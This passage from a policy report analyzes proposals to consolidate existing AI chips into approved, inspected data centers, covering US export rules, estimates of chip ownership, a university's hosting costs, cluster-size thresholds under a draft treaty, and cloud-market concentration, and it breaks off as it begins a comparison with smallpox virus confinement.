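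That limit covered every advanced chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, including chips bought earlier. A corporate group with 100,000 H100-equivalents could keep up to 25,000 outside the favored countries. If it already had 40,000 outside them, it would have had to move some into the favored countries or buy more chips there to comply. This limit came closer than any other US measure discussed here to controlling where existing chips could be. But it applied only to companies that wanted the authorization. An operator that never applied could keep running its old chips, and its suppliers could seek ordinary licenses for new ones.

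The November 2026 rule abolished the program. Dechert's account of the repeal, written partly for lenders that finance data centers, mentions no site that lost an approval. This is weak evidence that few or no sites had been approved, but it does suggest that ending the program caused little immediate disruption. For someone designing an approved-site system today, the program is more useful as a list of conditions than as evidence that those conditions work.

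BIS still approves companies by name in the United Arab Emirates. It eased its controls on the country in July 2026, and the November rule kept most of that easing. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of approval, and the exception for preapproved companies applies only if the regulations list both the recipient and every end user.

An approved Emirati operator would still need a license under section 744.24 before supplying a Chinese company with computing power equal to 1,000 H100s. BIS has therefore combined two of the permissions described earlier, an operator license for receiving chips and a customer license for renting them out. Neither license requires the operator to bring chips from elsewhere in the country into its buildings.

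### Selling chips to China under conditions

Until January 2026, BIS had a policy of denying licenses to export certain chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, on several conditions. The volume sold to China is capped at 50 percent of the volume sold in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The recipient must check its customers, and BIS wants information about remote users.

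The buyer must screen out certain remote users, particularly organizations on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The buyer also may not use the chips for military intelligence, missiles or military drones.

These conditions apply only to new sales, not to chips already in China. The American laboratory can establish what a chip is before export, but it cannot see who uses it afterward. BIS depends on the Chinese buyer for that, and the buyer would have to turn away paying customers and report on its own compliance. This may be adequate for a commercial license that BIS can refuse to renew, but a rival government under a treaty would want to verify compliance itself.

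In February 2026, Morgan Lewis described a heated debate over whether the conditions were too weak or so strict that they made sales effectively impossible. Both criticisms could be right, because paperwork can deter honest buyers without stopping dishonest ones from lying on the forms.

### Who checks the building?

Inspection is the part of confinement that current rules develop least. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

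| Measure | Does it reach chips already installed? | Who checks? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access license (section 744.24) | Yes, if they serve restricted companies above the threshold | Suppliers and operators, by checking customers | In force; existing operators have until February 17, 2027 |
| License for five countries | Only when a holder transfers them | BIS reviews applications; suppliers file monthly reports for exempt US companies | In force |
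| Data Center Validated End User program | Indirectly, through the 25 percent limit for some participants | US officials could review sites | Abolished |
| UAE approvals | Only when a holder transfers them | BIS approves recipients by name | In force |
| January 2026 rule for China | No | A US laboratory tests the chips; the buyer checks users | In force |
| Malaysian disclosure duty | Probably, through power use | Operators disclose; no inspection announced | Announced |

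A US draft of March 2026 would have gone further by tying very large chip orders to site visits, but the owner of an old cluster who bought no more chips would not have faced a visit. The November rule relies on what suppliers and operators find out about customers, and a supplier can meet most of its duties from an office in another country.

Lenders may add some scrutiny. A bank that finances a data center often depends on rent from a few large customers to be repaid, and a refused license could end that income. Dechert advises lenders to consider a project's dependence on particular customers and to secure rights to information when customers, ownership or uses change. A bank could therefore learn of a new Chinese tenant before BIS does. But the bank cares about repayment, so it has no reason to look for chips bought without a loan.

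Malaysia has announced something closer to a national register. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Regulators would learn little from import figures alone about chips that arrived before the requirement began. Data on power use could help fill that gap, since undeclared H100s still draw power, although a meter reading cannot distinguish AI chips from other equipment.

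The Malaysian government has a reason to collect these figures, because a record of imports and electricity use could support its case for more chips. When BIS decides whether to license chips for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. Operators would declare what they have to their own government, which could then decide how much to share with Washington.

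## How many chips would have to move, and at what cost?

Most of the world's AI computing capacity could stay where it is, because five companies with large data centers own about 71 percent of it. Moving chips would mainly affect owners with far fewer of them. Their costs would depend more on rack space and how long their chips sat idle than on transport.

### Who owns the installed chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips. Of these, 15.7 million belong to companies that researchers can name, 1.12 million to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else. The numbers come from *AI Chip Owners*, in which the research organization Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales figures, company accounts and analysts' reports.

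The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which matches the total that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips. The distinction matters because newer chips are faster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, owned about 520,000 GPUs at that date, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates them as equal to 852,000 H100s. (Epoch compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so its conversions can differ a little from those based on 16-bit speed.)

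| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.2% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.7% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 16.6% |

The first row is the total of 20.2 million multiplied by the 71 percent share that Epoch AI reports. Adding CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI brings the sum to 15.7 million, so the "traced" chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper seem to belong to seven companies. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

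The stock has grown quickly since then. Chip makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, which would put the total at about 31 million by mid-2026. If everyone else still held 16.6 percent, they would have about 5.2 million. Their share may have risen or fallen. The five largest owners increased theirs from 63 to 71 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

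"Everyone else" includes large owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI (known as neoclouds), national computing projects, businesses that run their own hardware, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia capacity in this group. The group also includes Tesla, which had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Many of these organizations keep thousands of chips together and could register them in place, as the largest companies could.

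CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate refers to computing capacity, those 15 companies hold less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents, or at most about a quarter of what everyone else owns. The remaining 2.5 million or more would belong to Asian cloud companies, national projects, businesses, laboratories and universities in unknown proportions.

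The size of Epoch's category is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the category because Epoch had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Smuggled chips would be harder to find than to move. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, probably from this part of the market.

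Knowing who owns a chip does not tell an authority where it is. Epoch does not track which country each company's chips are in, and its catalog of large data centers, built from public records and satellite images, covers only about 15 percent of the world's capacity. An authority could ask the biggest owners where their chips are. It might have to ask two companies about the same chips, though, because Oracle leases its data centers and does not control every building that holds its hardware.

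### Why small clusters cost more per chip

Each site adds some costs regardless of how many chips it holds. If an inspection visit cost $5,000, it would come to $208 per chip at a site with 24 H100s, just above the MIRI draft's threshold, and five cents per chip at a site with 100,000. A large site takes longer to inspect, but even a visit that cost 100 times as much would come to $5 per chip.

The same applies to a network connection, a hosting contract and a crew to unpack the servers. A large company also has staff who already do this work, while a university department with three servers may have one administrator who has never moved them.

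Consolidation lowers inspection costs by putting many owners' chips in one building, where inspectors can check them all in one visit. However, the owners must pay hosting fees and lose working time. Whether consolidation is worthwhile depends on how often inspectors need to visit.

### What one university would pay

Suppose a law requires a university to host its AI servers at an approved site in its own country. The university has eight servers with eight H100s each, or 64 GPUs in all. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster needs about 80 kilowatts.

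Two formulas give the largest items:

- Annual hosting = kilowatts × monthly price per kilowatt × 12
- Idle cost = GPUs × hours out of service × hourly rental price

Published figures suggest a rental price of about $2.60 an hour for an H100. Epoch assumed $2 an hour when it modeled CoreWeave's revenue for 2025, and it reported in May 2026 that prices for GPU time had risen by about 30 percent that year. The other prices below are round assumptions, and the actual cost could easily be half or double the estimate.

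| Item | Calculation | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and reinstallation | Assumed $2,500 per server | $20,000 |
| Idle time, two weeks | 64 × 336 hours × $2.60 | $56,000 |
| Hosting | 80 kW × $200 × 12 | $192,000 |
| Network connection | $1,500 × 12 | $18,000 |
| Share of inspection costs | Assumed | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$296,000** |

In later years, without the move and the idle time, the university would pay about $220,000 a year. The table leaves out electricity, assuming that the host bills for it separately and that it costs the same in both buildings. It also leaves out what the university would save by no longer cooling and maintaining its own server room. A university that has already paid for the cooling equipment in a modern server room would save little, but one about to replace that equipment might save a lot.

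Hosting makes up almost two-thirds of the first-year bill, so the total depends most on the monthly price per kilowatt. At $150, the annual hosting fee falls to $144,000, and at $300 it rises to $288,000. The number of kilowatts needed is also debatable. CoreWeave's disclosures imply about 1.47 kilowatts for each H100 once switches, storage and other equipment are included. At that rate, the university would need 94 kilowatts and pay another $34,000 a year.

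Each day out of service costs about $4,000. Two weeks of downtime is a reasonable target if the new racks are ready, but Epoch AI notes that in May 2025 CoreWeave needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into paid service. A 90-day delay would cost the university $359,000, more than all the other items combined. These figures are the cost of replacing the lost GPU time, so the real loss is smaller if researchers use the GPUs only half the time and can postpone their work.

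The network connection is cheap but can add to the delay. A dedicated link of 10 gigabits per second, running at full speed, would take about 22 hours to copy 100 terabytes of research data. A shared connection at a tenth of that speed would take more than nine days.

### Host, sell or rent?

Sixty-four H100s would have cost about $2 million at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues used. Their resale value in late 2026 depends on age, condition and warranty. If a buyer would pay $10,000 to $20,000 per GPU, which is also an assumption, the university could sell the cluster for $640,000 to $1.28 million. The first year at an approved site would then cost 23 to 46 percent of the cluster's resale value. Three years of hosting would cost $736,000, which is more than the cluster would sell for at the lower price.

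The university might still do well to keep them. Renting 64 H100s around the clock costs:

64 × 8,760 hours × $2.60 = about $1.46 million a year

Over three years that comes to $4.37 million. Keeping its own chips at the approved site for the same period would cost the university $736,000, plus about $210,000 for electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the $640,000 to $1.28 million it gave up by not selling them. The total is between $1.6 million and $2.2 million, even if the chips are worthless at the end.

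A university that rents pays only for the hours it uses, if the provider requires no minimum. Under these assumptions, renting is cheaper than hosting if the GPUs would be busy less than about 36 percent of the time at the lower resale price, or 51 percent at the higher one. A busy computing center would therefore choose hosting, while a laboratory that runs experiments for a few weeks before each conference deadline would do better to sell its GPUs and rent.

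A law that applied to everyone at once would change these prices. Many small owners would offer used servers in the same months, pushing resale values down, and those who sold would then compete to rent. The university might get less for its hardware than the example assumes and pay more to rent replacement capacity. The MIRI draft allows government purchases at a fixed price, which would protect owners from the fall in resale values. At the assumed prices, buying the university's cluster would cost as much as paying its hosting and other annual fees for three to six years.

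Registration in place would be much cheaper for owners. The $220,000 that the university would spend each year at the approved site would cover 44 inspections of its old server room at $5,000 a visit. If inspectors need only count the chips every three months, four visits would cost $20,000 a year, so moving the chips to save on inspections makes little financial sense. Under the MIRI draft, however, inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to monitor how the chips are used, and posting a permanent team at every university could easily cost more than hosting.

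### Is there room for the chips?

An upper bound on the data center capacity needed assumes that everyone outside China and the seven largest companies would have to move every chip. Their 3.36 million H100-equivalents would need 3.4 gigawatts, at about 1 kilowatt each. Their estimated holdings in mid-2026 would need 5.2 gigawatts. Including Chinese customers would add 1.1 gigawatts to the first figure, though large Chinese companies could presumably register their data centers where they are.

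One kilowatt is a fair average for a mixed stock of chips but low for older ones. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch estimates 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.16 kilowatts each. If all the chips to be moved were H100s drawing as much power as CoreWeave's, 3.36 million of them would need 4.9 gigawatts. Cooling would add to either figure. Epoch's estimates of chip power are lower because they leave out the rest of the data center. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports more than 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch says whole sites draw roughly twice as much as their chips.

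The upper bound of 3.4 gigawatts is four times the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had in operation at the end of 2025. CoreWeave planned to add about another 850 megawatts during 2026.

Vacant space in existing data centers could take some of the chips. Fitting all 3.4 gigawatts there would require 68 gigawatts of total data center capacity if 5 percent were vacant, or 170 gigawatts if 2 percent were. Epoch's data do not cover vacancy, and a worldwide average would be of limited use, since a hospital in Brazil could not use vacant space in Norway if its patient records had to stay in Brazil. An authority would need to know how much space is free in each region, how much power reaches it, and whether the operator has already promised it to another customer.

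Data centers appear to have little free space. Epoch attributes the 30 percent rise in rental prices to a tight supply of computing, driven mainly by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also estimates that at the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 79,000 GPUs waiting for data centers with power to run them. CoreWeave specializes in opening data centers, so if it has to wait, a university with eight used servers can't expect to find space quickly.

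Money is a smaller obstacle than grid connections at this scale. Hosting 3.36 million H100-equivalents at $200 per kilowatt per month would cost about $8 billion a year. That is less than 1 percent of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch expected to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Many neoclouds already pay for similar space, so the additional cost would be lower. A government could afford to subsidize the move, but a subsidy would not speed up grid connections.

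### Could owners meet a 120-day deadline?

Moving and connecting the servers could take less than 120 days. CoreWeave told investors that it installed more than 50,000 new GPUs in late 2025 within weeks of getting access to finished data centers. Small owners would work more slowly, but each would have far fewer machines to install.

The problem is the supply of finished data centers. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, its largest quarterly increase that year. Moving every chip in the upper bound would require 13 times that capacity in only slightly more time.

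The industry as a whole builds much faster. Sales of AI chips were about 4 million H100-equivalents per quarter in the second half of 2025. If new data centers kept pace, they would have made room for about 5.3 million every 120 days, and relocated chips would have needed nearly two-thirds of that space. Their owners would have had to compete for it with companies that had reserved it for new hardware, often long in advance. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but power needs grow more slowly because newer chips do more work per kilowatt. The share might therefore be below two-thirds in late 2026, depending on how many of the new chips went to owners who would later have to move them.

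The MIRI draft treaty would ease this competition by stopping the largest training runs. Companies would then probably need fewer new data centers, and some of the power they had reserved would become available. A domestic law that required consolidation but let AI companies keep expanding would not ease the competition.

Owners could also comply quickly by storing their chips switched off. Idle chips need a locked and guarded building but hardly any electricity, so governments could collect servers in declared warehouses within 120 days and connect them as space opened. The university would lose about $480,000 worth of computing time over those four months. If owners stored all 3.36 million H100-equivalents for that long, the loss at rental prices would reach $25 billion, three times the annual hosting bill. So 120 days looks long enough to remove chips from unapproved buildings, at least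 where the authority knows about them, but too short to do so while keeping them all running.

The relocated chips would need far less space if most neoclouds and national projects registered in place. If only a tenth of the chips in the upper bound had to move, they would need about 340 megawatts, not much more than CoreWeave added in its best quarter of 2025. With preparation, that might be possible in 120 days. Over two years, the period the drafters allow for finding the smallest clusters, even the full 3.4 gigawatts would fill only about a tenth of the new space if building continued at its late-2025 pace. How long the deadline needs to be therefore depends on what share of chips is in small clusters, which nobody has measured.

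### How the threshold changes the number of owners

A higher threshold would exempt many small owners while leaving most of the world's computing capacity under supervision. The largest number of clusters the rule could cover among everyone else is their 3.36 million H100-equivalents divided by the threshold. The last column prices four visits a year to each cluster at $5,000.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Maximum number of clusters | Data centers of that power, all kinds | Maximum annual cost of visits |
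|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 210,000 | No estimate | $4.2 billion |
| 100 | 33,600 | 10,000 to 30,000 | $670 million |
| 1,000 | 3,360 | About 1,300 to 30,000 | $67 million |
| 10,000 | 336 | 335 to 1,325 | $6.7 million |

The real numbers must be well below these maximums, which assume that every chip sits in a cluster only just large enough to count. A neocloud with 50,000 H100s in one building has as many chips as more than 3,000 clusters of the minimum size. The visit costs are more reliable for comparing thresholds than for setting a budget, because inspectors would spend much longer at a site with 10,000 chips than at one with 16.

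Koopmanschap and Barten use data center counts that Pilz and Heim made in 2023. Those counts include data centers with no AI chips and probably miss many that belong to businesses or are in China. They also count buildings rather than owners, even though one building can hold hardware from dozens of customers and one company can own dozens of buildings. The estimate for 1,000 H100-equivalents is especially vague because it only fills the gap between the rows on either side.

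With a threshold of 10,000 chips, hardly any owners would have to move their hardware. The rule would apply to major cloud companies, large laboratories and national projects, and their sites could become monitored facilities under the MIRI draft. A threshold of 1,000 would also cover smaller cloud companies and research centers, some of which would have to move their chips to better-secured buildings. The university with 64 H100s and the hospital with 32 would have no obligation unless the threshold fell below 100.

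Lowering the threshold from 100 chips to 16 would therefore matter most to small institutions. It could multiply the number of covered clusters by six but might add little capacity. If 10,000 institutions each had 50 H100s, they would hold 500,000 in total, or 2.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Governments would be paying to move or inspect all these chips to enforce the MIRI draft's low limit on training.

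The figure of 10,000 institutions is only an illustration, because public data don't cover clusters this small. Epoch AI has listed more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, but the list covers leading machines and can't be used to count the departments that own three servers. A government could collect the missing numbers by requiring owners to declare their chips before it decided which ones had to move. It could then work out how much space to prepare. Spending a few months collecting declarations would cost less than choosing a threshold first and then leaving thousands of servers in storage.

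## What would happen to owners who run chips on their own premises?

After declaring its chips, the owner of a small cluster would have to register the servers where they are and admit inspectors, move them to a host, sell them to a cloud company, cut its holdings below the threshold, or seek an exemption. US export rules don't require this choice of an owner who keeps its chips and doesn't rent them out. The MIRI draft would require it, and the hospital with 32 H100s would not have all five options.

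### Which choices are open?

Registering the chips where they are would disrupt the hospital least, but under the draft's notes only large data centers could do this, and smaller groups of chips may have to move into them. A domestic law could be more lenient, since lawmakers would not have to convince a rival government.

The exceptions that Scher and colleagues allow for medical technology concern how much training a project may do. Article V has no such exception for where the chips are located, so a hospital with permission for a large medical training run would still have to carry it out in a declared facility.

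The hospital could sell 16 of its chips and keep the other 16, which would roughly double the time its training jobs take. But Article V also bars governments from reassigning chips to make a covered cluster stop counting as one. This rule is presumably aimed at hidden chips, but its wording also covers chips sold to an approved site, so the hospital would want a ruling before it sold any. The threshold could also fall. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the inspectorate could lower it immediately for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then keep the change in place. If the threshold fell to eight, the hospital's remaining 16 chips would again be too many.

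Selling everything is simpler, because the draft presumes approval for sales within and between member countries. But the hospital would then have no hardware of its own to use if rental prices rose.

Hosting can require owners to separate computers that work together, a problem cloud customers don't face. To make inspection easier, Article V asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers that do not directly support them. Storage attached to the GPUs would probably be allowed, but the hospital's records system would not, so the hospital would have to split a working installation in two and send data between the parts. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the machines could cause more inconvenience than it saves.

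### Matching the choice to the owner

The matches below are judgments based on what each kind of owner does with its chips. They assume the law would let small owners with a good reason register their chips and keep them on site, which the MIRI draft does not guarantee.

| Owner | Common reasons to keep chips in-house | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| University | A busy shared cluster; experiments on the hardware itself | Hosting, with a few chips kept on campus for experiments |
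| Hospital | Patient records; scanners that feed the chips directly | Registration in place, or a host in the same country |
| Bank | Customer data; very fast responses | Registration in place |
| Defense body | Networks with no outside connection | An approved site run by the government |
| Small AI firm | Lower cost when the chips are always busy | Hosting if they are busy, otherwise selling and renting |
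| Hobbyist | Low cost, privacy, curiosity | Staying below the threshold |

Patient-data law may determine whether the hospital can use hosting. Such laws often let a hospital use an outside company under a suitable contract but restrict sending records abroad. Hosting is then possible only if the hospital's own country has an approved site with free space.

Hospitals and banks would also worry about inspectors, wherever their chips were. Before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a hospital would have to report all its training code and data to the inspectorate and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Thirty-two H100s working at half their peak 8-bit speed reach that threshold in less than four days. The draft would require the inspectorate to log access and protect the data against copying, and it would bar inspectors from taking storage devices away. Its notes mention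 health information and banking secrecy. But the inspectorate could also ask for copies of the trained model, and it would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The same rules would apply to a bank in Zurich that trained a large fraud-detection model on its own premises.

Inspectors might check some clusters without seeing code or data. Scher and Thiergart think their limits on network traffic could work this way. An isolated defense network already meets those limits, since it has no outside connection. It would still have to be small, because 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on their own in about three months. The traffic limits would suit the hospital badly. A CT scan can take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a page of text, so a connection slow enough to rule out joint training might also be too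 slow for the hospital's scans.

Small AI firms would lose more from the draft's other rules than from moving their chips. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, which would be capped at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A firm that adapts published models for its customers would reach that cap in about 18 days on 64 H100s. Under a domestic law that did not restrict research or training, the firm's main concern would be the cost of hosting.

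Most hobbyists would notice very little. Governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, so somebody who bought two H100s might appear in a sales record. The rules could more easily affect a club, because chips that work together count as one cluster even when they are in different homes. If members linked gaming computers totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents and trained a model on them, the club would have a covered cluster that would be impractical to move to a data center.

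### Is remote access "overly onerous"?

Scher and colleagues think not, because remote use is already common in cloud computing. This is good evidence that remote use is practical. Many university researchers already log in to a machine in another building and would hardly notice if it moved to another city. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 500 kilometers away adds at least five milliseconds to each round trip. That delay makes no difference to an overnight job or to a doctor waiting for a scan result.

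The cloud's popularity is weak evidence of how moving chips off-site would affect organizations that run their own, because they could usually have rented instead and decided not to. Placing their chips in a host's data center would meet some of their objections to renting. For example, an owner that bought chips because renting a busy machine costs too much could keep using the hardware it has paid for. The move would do more harm to a bank that responds to market prices in microseconds, or to a laboratory that uses its chips to steer an instrument in real time.

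Engineers who study power use, cooling or chip security need physical access to the hardware, because they open servers, attach probes and sometimes destroy parts. The MIRI draft depends on this work, since its member countries would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, and testers have to attack real chips to find out whether the protection works. Sixteen H100s would be enough for much of this research. Studying how large numbers of chips communicate would take more chips, and those researchers would need a laboratory inside an approved site.

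The claim is therefore reasonable for most computing on shared university clusters and for small firms with ordinary data. It is much weaker for isolated networks, real-time control and research on the hardware. In these cases, a law could let owners register their chips and keep them on site, but this would require more inspection visits.

### What a hosting contract can protect

An owner would first want to keep title to its chips. Its contract with the host data center should list the chips' serial numbers and state that neither the host nor its creditors can claim them if the host goes bankrupt. The register required by Article V would already list serial numbers for chips that have them. Adding the owner's name would give the owner an official record to rely on in a dispute.

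Guaranteed access is harder to secure. A host can promise repair times and pay compensation for each hour of failure, but compensation would not get the hospital's scans read during an outage. The hospital would want a small reserve of chips in its own building, and 16 H100s would be within the draft's threshold. Here too, the ban on reassigning chips makes it unclear whether this would be allowed, so a consolidation law should explicitly allow owners to keep such a reserve.

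A contract alone wouldn't protect owners from high prices, because the law would force them to buy hosting and every host would know it. For the university with 64 H100s, the difference between $150 and $300 per kilowatt a month came to $144,000 a year. An authority could cap the monthly price or make hosts publish one price for all customers. It should also limit fees for leaving, since an owner who can't afford to move again has little bargaining power when the contract is up for renewal.

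To guard against the host's staff, owners can ask for locked cages, encrypted storage and a record of everyone who touches the machines. Their contract with the host does not bind inspectors, police or courts, so the law or treaty has to limit what they may see and copy.

The value of getting the hardware back depends on how long the rule lasts. After a two-year emergency measure, the university's H100s would still be useful. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement might have to last for decades, and by then the chips would be scrap. Under a rule that long, an owner would need the right to replace old chips at the host's site, but no host could guarantee this because the Executive Council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips. For a shorter rule, the law should set a deadline for the authority to approve returns, since under the draft, chips could not leave the site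 without the inspectorate's permission.

Under the draft, inspectors could have chips switched off if they could not verify how the chips were being used. A contract can't prevent that, but it can determine whether the owner keeps paying for rack space while the chips are off. The law is unsettled on whether the government would owe the owner compensation.

### Dependence on a few cloud companies

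Owners who sold their chips, or who could find no other host for them, would depend on cloud companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40 percent of what UK customers spend on these services, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Worldwide, Amazon had 28 percent of the market in early 2026, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent, as reported in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

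The law firm Mills & Reeve says that less than 1 percent of customers switch providers or use several. It blames incompatible services, discounts tied to spending commitments, and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that switching is particularly rare among smaller businesses, the group that most owners of small clusters would join. Customers might stay partly because they are satisfied, and many told the CMA that they valued the services. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’* that it faces healthy competition.

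These findings apply more to a hospital that rents from the cloud than to one that keeps its own machines in someone else's data center. The second hospital could move without changing its software, since one rack of H100s works much like another. Leaving would still be difficult because it would have to find free rack space elsewhere, get approval and ship the servers.

Regulators have been slow to change the market. The CMA's inquiry recommended formal investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which could have led to binding duties. In March 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to drop egress fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding.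 In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, an executive of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such promises are hard to enforce.

By October 2026 the CMA had concluded that the companies could do more, and in November it began collecting further evidence, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA could still open a formal investigation of cloud services, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026). It has made more progress on Microsoft's business software. It found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some programs than it charges customers of its own cloud, so a customer's software bill can depend on whose data center it uses. A cap on hosting prices would not cover that cost. The CMA expects to decide by February 13, 2027, whether to give Microsoft's business software the legal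 status that would allow the CMA to intervene.

The European Union has moved at a similar pace. After an investigation that began in November 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", a status with special legal duties. The companies would have six months to comply after a final decision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. CNA reported on November 30, 2026, that the Commission was set to confirm the finding.

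Sixteen months after the British decision, the CMA was still relying mainly on voluntary steps by the cloud companies. A consolidation law with a 120-day deadline would send new customers into this market long before regulators had finished their work on it, and those customers could no longer run large clusters themselves.

### The power to switch customers off

Nobody can remotely disable the 32 H100s in the hospital's basement, which is part of their value to the hospital. Moving them to a licensed or inspected data center would give some control over them to the data center's operator and to any government that can give that operator orders.

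Under existing US rules, a data center's customer can lose access through no fault of its own. If BIS refuses a foreign data center the license it needs to keep supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, a retailer could lose the machines it rents there because it is headquartered in China. A company that keeps its own chips on its own premises does not depend on a data center's license, though it may still need US permission to buy more.

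Countries could face the same problem. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding governments that join their agreement with access to AI infrastructure, which can also be withdrawn. Their draft limits this danger by having each country consolidate chips on its own territory. A country that closed its small sites and sent the users to foreign cloud companies would lose that protection. ITPro reports that European critics already complain of relying too much on American technology, and the CMA considers it important for resilience that governments and critical organizations do not depend too heavily on one supplier.

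### Putting many owners in one building

A professionally run site is probably safer than a hospital basement, but its failures affect more people at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing their server room to fire or flood. On average, one hospital a year loses its chips. If all 100 move to a site where the chance is 0.2 percent, the average falls to one hospital every five years, but if the site fails, all 100 lose their chips on the same day. Dividing the hospitals evenly among five such sites would keep the lower average and limit any one disaster to 20 hospitals.

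Pooling also creates a cluster that could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP much faster than any one owner's chips. One group of 32 H100s would need about a year, while sixty such groups connected in one building could do it in about six days. A government that seized this hospital equipment would have a useful training center. Operators could reduce this risk by keeping the connections between different owners' racks slow, and inspectors would need to check that they stayed slow.

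Scher and colleagues see it as partly an advantage that pooled chips are easier to attack, because they expect countries to be less tempted to break the agreement if others could quickly destroy their chips. But an owner who had followed every rule could lose its hardware because its government broke the agreement. The drafters chose not to require that sites be far from cities, arguing that governments could probably shut data centers down without much harm to people nearby and that many data centers are already near cities. They also mention that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities, which would be alarming if the building housed a hospital's diagnostic system.

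The largest data centers would already be tempting targets, so adding the hospital's 32 chips would barely increase the incentive to attack them. But the move would expose the hospital to the consequences of an attack. Governments could avoid this by giving small owners separate sites.

### How owners could keep more independence

Private ownership could continue, as it would under the MIRI draft. The hospital could still sell its chips or decide what lawful work they do, which would protect its investment. But ownership would not stop the host from denying it access to them, so ownership needs to come with the contract terms above.

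Licensing many operators would help limit prices and any one operator's power to cut customers off. A group of universities, or the hospitals in one region, could own and run an approved site together and elect its managers. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and under the draft they could order a country to close some of them. Licenses alone might not be enough. Pinsent Masons says the concentrated market makes it harder for small providers to grow, and smaller cloud companies say they struggle to win public contracts, according to Tech Policy Press. A government that wanted independent hosts could promise them the business of its own universities and hospitals.

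Public compute, which is computing time that a government pays for and allocates, would suit researchers who need many chips for a few weeks a year. It could also compensate a university that had sold its cluster at a low price. But the government would be both regulator and supplier, and a researcher who had criticized its policies might worry that their next application would be rejected. An independent committee could allocate the time instead, using published criteria and allowing appeals. Public compute would do little for a bank or a defense laboratory whose data must stay in its own building, and these owners would still need a way to register their chips where they are.

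## What happened when other things already widely held were confined to approved sites?

Governments have tried several times to confine dangerous viruses and bacteria that laboratories already held. Known stocks of smallpox virus, once kept in many laboratories, are now kept in two. The effort to certify every laboratory that keeps poliovirus is far behind schedule. The United States has licensed laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola and similar agents for more than twenty years, and that program provides some evidence on costs. AI chips are more numerous and more valuable than any of these materials, and far more organizations depend on them every day.

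### Smallpox virus

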